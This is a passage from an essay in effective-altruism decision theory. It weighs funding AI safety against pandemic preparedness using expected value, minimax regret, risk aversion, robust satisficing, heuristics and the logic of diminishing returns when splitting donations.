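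By their rough costing, the package would spend about $300 billion on biodefence and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance. On the figures above, the AI share would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points over the decade, and the biodefence share if it lowered the risk by about 0.046 points. Their starting estimates, taken from Toby Ord, imply a risk per decade of about 1 percentage point from AI and 0.3 from engineered pandemics. To break even, the AI money would therefore need to remove about 0.15% of the risk it targets, and the biodefence money about 15%.

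Biodefence has a second justification that AI safety lacks. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, which suggests a 1% chance each year. Reducing that chance by a fifth would be worth about $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biodefence measures would cost. This argument relies on disasters that have happened, so someone who distrusts every forecast about superintelligence or engineered plagues can still accept it. It is probably the best reason to call preparedness the safer bet, though it concerns the next few decades and not the far future.

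Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to adopt this approach in politics. They think voters wouldn't accept heavy sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of the reduction because the best measures come first and later ones add less. Measures also overlap. If two measures would each halve a 1% risk, the first removes 0.5 percentage points and the second only another 0.25.

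Refuges are the main exception. They would save few of the people alive today, so cost-benefit analysis gives little reason to build them. Shulman and Thornley suggest persuading citizens to pay for them out of moral concern, and calculate that $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. Almost all of a refuge's value depends on outcome robustness, as in the island example. Most of the case for a respirator stockpile, however, would remain even if nobody could tell whether survival is good for the far future.

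A longtermist can fund the stockpile for this reason, but the reason itself isn't longtermist. It also means comparing preparedness with other ways to help people alive today, such as bed nets. On the optimistic estimate that $1 billion would remove one percentage point of extinction risk from disease, Snyder-Beattie's plan would save 80 million lives in expectation, at about $12.50 each. With 50 years of life per person, that is 25 cents a life-year, against about $100 for the best health charities. The estimate could be 400 times too high and the plan would still match those charities, although many of the people saved would not have been born yet if the risk is spread over a century. The earlier figure for AI safety, 0.8 points per billion dollars, gives about $16 a life if an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. Near-term benefits can therefore justify both kinds of work, but they don't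 clearly favour preparedness.

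## Should a decision-maker prefer the robust option?

The sixth premise of the argument for preparedness is that people facing deep uncertainty should favour actions that remain beneficial across a range of plausible assumptions. The leading general rules for making decisions differ on whether this is good advice.

The break-even calculation gave a value of 0.245*t* for AI-focused work and 0.015*t* for preparedness, where *t* is the share of each risk that a given sum removes. If the AI work has a chance *p* of doing 0.245*t* of good and otherwise does the same amount of harm, its expected value is (2*p* − 1) × 0.245*t*. For now, preparedness is treated as certain to deliver its 0.015*t*.

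### Three rules applied to one choice

Someone who maximises expected value should prefer the AI work when (2*p* − 1) × 0.245*t* exceeds 0.015*t*, which happens when *p* is above about 0.53. They need to be only slightly more than 50% confident that the work helps, because the AI risk is so much larger.

But suppose a donor can say only that *p* lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The expected value of the AI work could then be anything from −0.049*t* to +0.049*t*. Under the worst-case rule, the donor chooses the option whose lowest expected value in that range is highest. That option is preparedness, because its lowest value is 0.015*t* and the AI work's is −0.049*t*.

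Minimax regret is a different kind of caution. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best available option, and the donor chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| If *p* is | Regret from choosing AI work | Regret from choosing preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.015*t* + 0.049*t* = 0.064*t* | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.049*t* − 0.015*t* = 0.034*t* |

Preparedness is again the better choice, because its largest regret is 0.034*t*, compared with 0.064*t* for AI work. With a more favourable range, however, the two cautious rules lead to different choices.

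| Range for *p* | Value of AI work | Expected value at the midpoint | Worst case | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40–0.60 | −0.049*t* to +0.049*t* | Preparedness | Preparedness | Preparedness |
| 0.45–0.65 | −0.025*t* to +0.074*t* | AI work | Preparedness | AI work |
| 0.55–0.75 | +0.025*t* to +0.123*t* | AI work | AI work | AI work |

In this example, minimax regret always agrees with expected value at the midpoint of the range, so it gives no special weight to a stable sign. Only the worst-case rule does, and following it can mean giving up a large possible gain. If *p* could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.9, the AI work would do good throughout the range and could be worth as much as 0.196*t*. The donor would still have to choose preparedness, because at the bottom of the range the AI work is worth 0.010*t* and preparedness is worth 0.015*t*.

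Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, describe a milder version, which scores each option by

(1 − α) × highest expected value + α × lowest expected value

where α measures pessimism. Setting α to 1 gives the worst-case rule. With *p* between 0.4 and 0.6, the AI work scores higher than preparedness only if α is below about 0.35, so the donor would have to be something of an optimist. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, object that this kind of rule ignores everything between the two extremes. For the far future, the extremes are estimates that give real weight to astronomical suffering or to flourishing across the galaxy, and it seems wrong to let those alone decide.

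A stranger defect of minimax regret is that adding an option the donor would reject can change which of the other options it favours. Take the range from 0.45 to 0.65, where it favours AI work, and suppose the donor could also fund a campaign against such work, worth +0.1*t* at the bottom of the range and −0.1*t* at the top. The campaign's largest regret is 0.174*t*, so the donor won't choose it. But adding it raises the largest regret from AI work to 0.125*t* and from preparedness to only 0.085*t*, so minimax regret now favours preparedness.

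These results all depend on what happens when AI work fails. If unsuccessful work achieved nothing instead of doing harm, the value of AI work would be *p* × 0.245*t*. Even at *p* = 0.4 that is 0.098*t*, more than six times the value of preparedness. The cautious rules therefore count against work that might backfire, but not against work that will probably just fail. The rules become unnecessary if a dollar spent on biosecurity removes more than 3.3 times as large a share of the risk, because preparedness then has the higher expected value at every *p* from 0.4 to 0.6.

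### Aversion to risk

People can also be cautious when they know the probabilities exactly. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted utility, a gamble with two possible results is worth

worse result + *r*(*p*) × (better result − worse result)

where *p* is the chance of the better result and *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*², which treats a 60% chance as if it were 36%. That person would prefer the AI work to preparedness only if *p* were above about 0.73.

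This calculation is about risk in what the donor achieves. Aversion to risk in how the whole future turns out can have very different effects. Greaves and MacAskill think this second kind of risk aversion strengthens the case for longtermism, since the work they recommend reduces the chance of catastrophe. That is right if extinction is the worst possible outcome. But suppose that, if humanity survives, there is a 70% chance of a future worth +100 and a 30% chance of one worth −100, and that extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is +40, but its risk-weighted value with *r*(*p*) = *p*² is −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2. Someone this cautious would have no long-term reason to prevent extinction by pandemic, though they might have a strong reason to prevent AI from creating a terrible future. Greaves and colleagues accept that this kind of risk aversion can count either way, and refer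 readers to work by Buchak and another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew.

### Robust decision-making

Robert Lempert's robust decision-making is a procedure rather than a formula. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, presents it as a way to make better decisions without better predictions. Analysts simulate many futures, look for the conditions in which a plan fails, revise the plan, and then search for futures in which the revised plan also fails. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, this process leaves a few trade-offs that people must weigh for themselves.

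One way to weigh them is robust satisficing, which Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose in *What Makes A Good Decision?* It means deciding what result would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. If any positive value is good enough, preparedness succeeds across the whole range of *p* from 0.4 to 0.6, and the AI work succeeds in only half of it. If the donor wants at least 0.03*t*, preparedness never succeeds, while the AI work does when *p* is above about 0.56. So the rule favours safe projects only when the donor sets a low threshold.

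Counting "half of the range" also seems to treat every value of *p* as equally likely, although the method is meant for people who can't justify such probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad raise a similar worry but think it may be answerable. They compare robust satisficing to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Each member of the imagined committee could likewise approve every project that is good enough by their own estimates.

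The most useful part of the procedure may be the search for better options. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of planners who use early results to design an arrangement of flood walls that nobody had considered. Similarly, if a proposed limit on AI development does harm mainly when one country adopts it alone, an AI funder could support a version that takes effect only once other countries have joined. If that change raised *p* from 0.55 to 0.9, the value of the work would increase eightfold, from 0.0245*t* to 0.196*t*.

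### Caution about one's own impact

Greaves and colleagues argue that a benevolent person should care about how good the world is, not about how much of the good they did themselves. For a cautious person, these two concerns can conflict.

Suppose a coin toss determines how bad a disaster will be. If it lands heads, 10 people will survive without help, and if it lands tails, nobody will. One project would save 10 more people either way, leaving 20 survivors on heads and 10 on tails. Another would save nobody on heads and 21 people on tails, leaving 10 survivors on heads and 21 on tails. The second project is better for the world, because both projects give a 50% chance of 10 survivors, but the second gives a 50% chance of 21 rather than 20. But a donor who strongly dislikes risk in their own impact would choose the first, because it is certain to save 10 people.

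The same caution can make a group of donors do worse than they could have. Imagine two urns, one with 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Somebody will draw one ball from each. Two donors must each choose an urn to bet on, but the first always bets on black and the second always bets on red. A winning bet on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a winning bet on the unknown urn saves 10.5.

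If both donors choose the same urn, exactly one of them will win, so they could save 10.5 lives for certain by both choosing the unknown urn. But suppose each thinks their chance of winning there is between 40% and 60%, and picks the urn with the higher worst-case expectation. That expectation is 0.4 × 10.5 = 4.2 lives for the unknown urn and 5 for the known urn, so both choose the known urn and save only 10 lives in total.

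People may still want to be sure that they personally made a difference, perhaps because it would make their lives more meaningful. Someone who spends a career trying to prevent extinction will almost certainly never know that they succeeded, which is understandably discouraging. Greaves and colleagues reply that it is odd to look for meaning in benevolence and then pursue it in a way that does less good.

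This reply is persuasive against someone who funds respirators mainly to feel certain of having helped, but less so against someone who thinks AI work may do harm. The urn example works because one donor's loss is the other's gain, and the unknown urn saves more lives overall. If many AI projects could backfire in the same way, such as by making companies complacent, their failures would not cancel out, and more donors would increase the damage.

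### Caution about the state of the world

The two donors showed ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. It could seem to count against longtermism, because nobody knows the chance that a project will prevent extinction. Greaves and MacAskill share the fairly widespread view that ambiguity aversion is irrational, although some philosophers defend the preference. They also say that an altruist who has it should want less ambiguity about the state of the world, rather than about their own contribution.

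Their example also uses two urns. Suppose you already stand to win $100 if the unknown urn produces a red ball, and you can add a bet on black from either urn. Choosing the unknown urn guarantees you $100, so adding the more ambiguous bet removes all ambiguity about your winnings. Similarly, estimates of the risk of extinction already vary enormously, and Greaves and MacAskill see no reason to think funding pandemic preparedness makes the risk more ambiguous.

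They were defending longtermist work in general, but their distinction also affects the choice between preparedness and AI. Suppose *p* is 0.55 and the biological risk is 2%, but the AI risk could be from 5% to 50%.

| AI risk | Chance of surviving both risks | Gain from AI work | Gain from preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | 0.005*t* | 0.019*t* |
| 50% | 49% | 0.049*t* | 0.010*t* |

A donor who is cautious about their own impact would choose preparedness, because its lowest gain is 0.010*t*, compared with 0.005*t* for the AI work. If the donor is instead cautious about the state of the world, they would look at the worst situation humanity might be in (the second row), where the AI work does about five times as much good.

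However, if *p* could be as low as 0.4, the AI work would be worth −0.098*t* in the second row, and both donors would choose preparedness. A cautious altruist therefore has good reason to avoid AI work if they seriously doubt whether it helps or harms, but not if they are only unsure how large the AI risk is.

### Doing nothing is also a gamble

A donor who does nothing leaves humanity facing the same 25% risk from AI and 2% risk from disease. Doing nothing looks safe in these calculations because it scores zero.

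The result can also depend on what counts as "doing nothing". Suppose a foundation already funds AI work and measures its impact against carrying on as before. If *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6, switching to preparedness could be worth anything from −0.034*t* to +0.064*t*. Under the worst-case rule, the foundation should stay with AI work, because that has a guaranteed score of zero. By the same reasoning, a foundation that already funds preparedness should stay with preparedness. The two foundations have identical beliefs and follow the same rule, so their different past grants are a poor reason for them to reach opposite conclusions. Comparing how good the world would be under each option avoids this problem.

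The worst-case rule doesn't reliably favour preparedness either. Someone persuaded by the unawareness argument may be unsure whether preparedness is good for the far future. If the chance that it is good also lies between 0.4 and 0.6, its value ranges from −0.003*t* to +0.003*t*, and the rule ranks doing nothing above both kinds of work. That is hard to accept, because doing nothing has unpredictable long-run effects too.

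### The case for simple rules

A donor who can't settle these disputes might follow a rule of thumb, such as "fund whatever most clearly helps". Thorstad and Mogensen defend simple rules by separating how to decide from which option is best. There may be a sensible way to decide even if nobody can tell which option is best.

Simple rules take less effort, and they sometimes give better results than complicated ones. People can predict the winners of tennis matches quite well by choosing the only player whose name they recognise. The statistical explanation is that

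expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Bias is a model's tendency to be wrong in the same direction every time. Variance is how much its predictions would change if someone fitted it to different data. A complicated model usually has less bias but more variance, because it picks up accidental patterns. Bias squared plus variance gives the amount they add to a model's expected squared error. A simple model with a bias of 3 and a variance of 1 adds 10, while a complicated model with a bias of 1 and a variance of 16 adds 17, so the complicated model does worse even though it leaves less out.

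Models of the far future are especially vulnerable to this problem because they need many inputs, depend on guesses about things like the speed of space travel, and make predictions that nobody can check against actual outcomes.

But Thorstad and Mogensen don't recommend simple rules for every decision. They think that someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of the long-term effects. Someone with $500 should let a larger organisation decide if possible, and otherwise use a rough model. They suggest ignoring the long term altogether only for everyday decisions, such as when to get up. Their argument therefore gives a large foundation little reason to choose respirators by rule of thumb.

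*Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* questions whether rules that work for familiar problems would also work for the far future. This objection is strong because researchers could compare the tennis rule with the results of matches, but nobody can check whether favouring a stable sign leads to a better world in a thousand years. The detailed models can't be tested this way either, so the objection doesn't show that they are better. Simple rules are easier to defend for nearer goals, such as keeping hospitals open during the next pandemic.

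### Should a funder split the money?

Many donors respond to uncertainty by dividing their money among causes. Greaves and colleagues discuss a man with $1,000 to give to a charity that distributes malaria nets or one that treats parasitic worms. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run, but expects the nets to do slightly more good on average. If the two chances are independent, splitting his gift lowers the chance that he does no good from 50% to 25%. But he should also expect to do less good than if he gave everything to the nets, so splitting mainly benefits his own peace of mind.

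Minimax regret favours splitting, even if each extra dollar does as much good as the last. With *p* between 0.4 and 0.6, giving about 35% to AI work and 65% to preparedness reduces the largest regret from 0.034*t* to 0.022*t*. But at *p* = 0.4 this mixture does slightly more harm than good, with a value of about −0.007*t*, so combining a safe project with a risky one doesn't necessarily make the portfolio safe.

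A better reason to split is that returns usually diminish, which Greaves and MacAskill say researchers have observed in many fields. Suppose *p* is 0.6, so that AI work is worth 0.049*t* and preparedness 0.015*t* when each has received the same amount of money. Suppose also that the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent in that field. Funders as a group should then put about 77% of their money into AI work and 23% into preparedness.

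If other funders have so far spent $90 million on AI work and $10 million on preparedness, the next dollar does nearly three times as much good in preparedness. A donor with $1 million should therefore give all of it to preparedness. The next dollar does equal good in both fields only after preparedness receives about $17.5 million more, so a donor with $50 million should give about $25 million to each. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason for governments and very large foundations to split their spending, but a small donor does more good by giving to the field that others have underfunded. Diminishing returns don't justify any spending on AI work that probably does harm.

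The number of donors matters too. Suppose a hundred people with $1 million each notice the gap at the same time. If they all give to preparedness, they will bring its total to $110 million, far more than its share. Only about $37 million of their combined $100 million should go there. If they can coordinate, 37 of them can give everything to preparedness and the other 63 everything to AI work. If they can't coordinate or see what the others are giving, each could split their gift in the same proportion. A donor who can see where the money has gone doesn't need to split.

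Personal fit, meaning how well a job suits someone's abilities, matters more when choosing a career than when choosing where to donate. At *p* = 0.55, AI work is worth about 1.6 times as much as preparedness, so an engineer who would be twice as productive designing air filters should do that instead. At *p* = 0.9, AI work is worth 13 times as much, and few people are that much better suited to preparedness.

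Personal fit is a reason for different people to specialise in different fields, which means the community as a whole works on both. It is rarely a reason for one person to split their time between the two, since they would have to master both. The exceptions are jobs that need both kinds of knowledge, such as testing whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, and short trials early in a career to see which field suits someone better. Donors can fund laboratory work without being good at it, although they may choose better grants in a field they know well.
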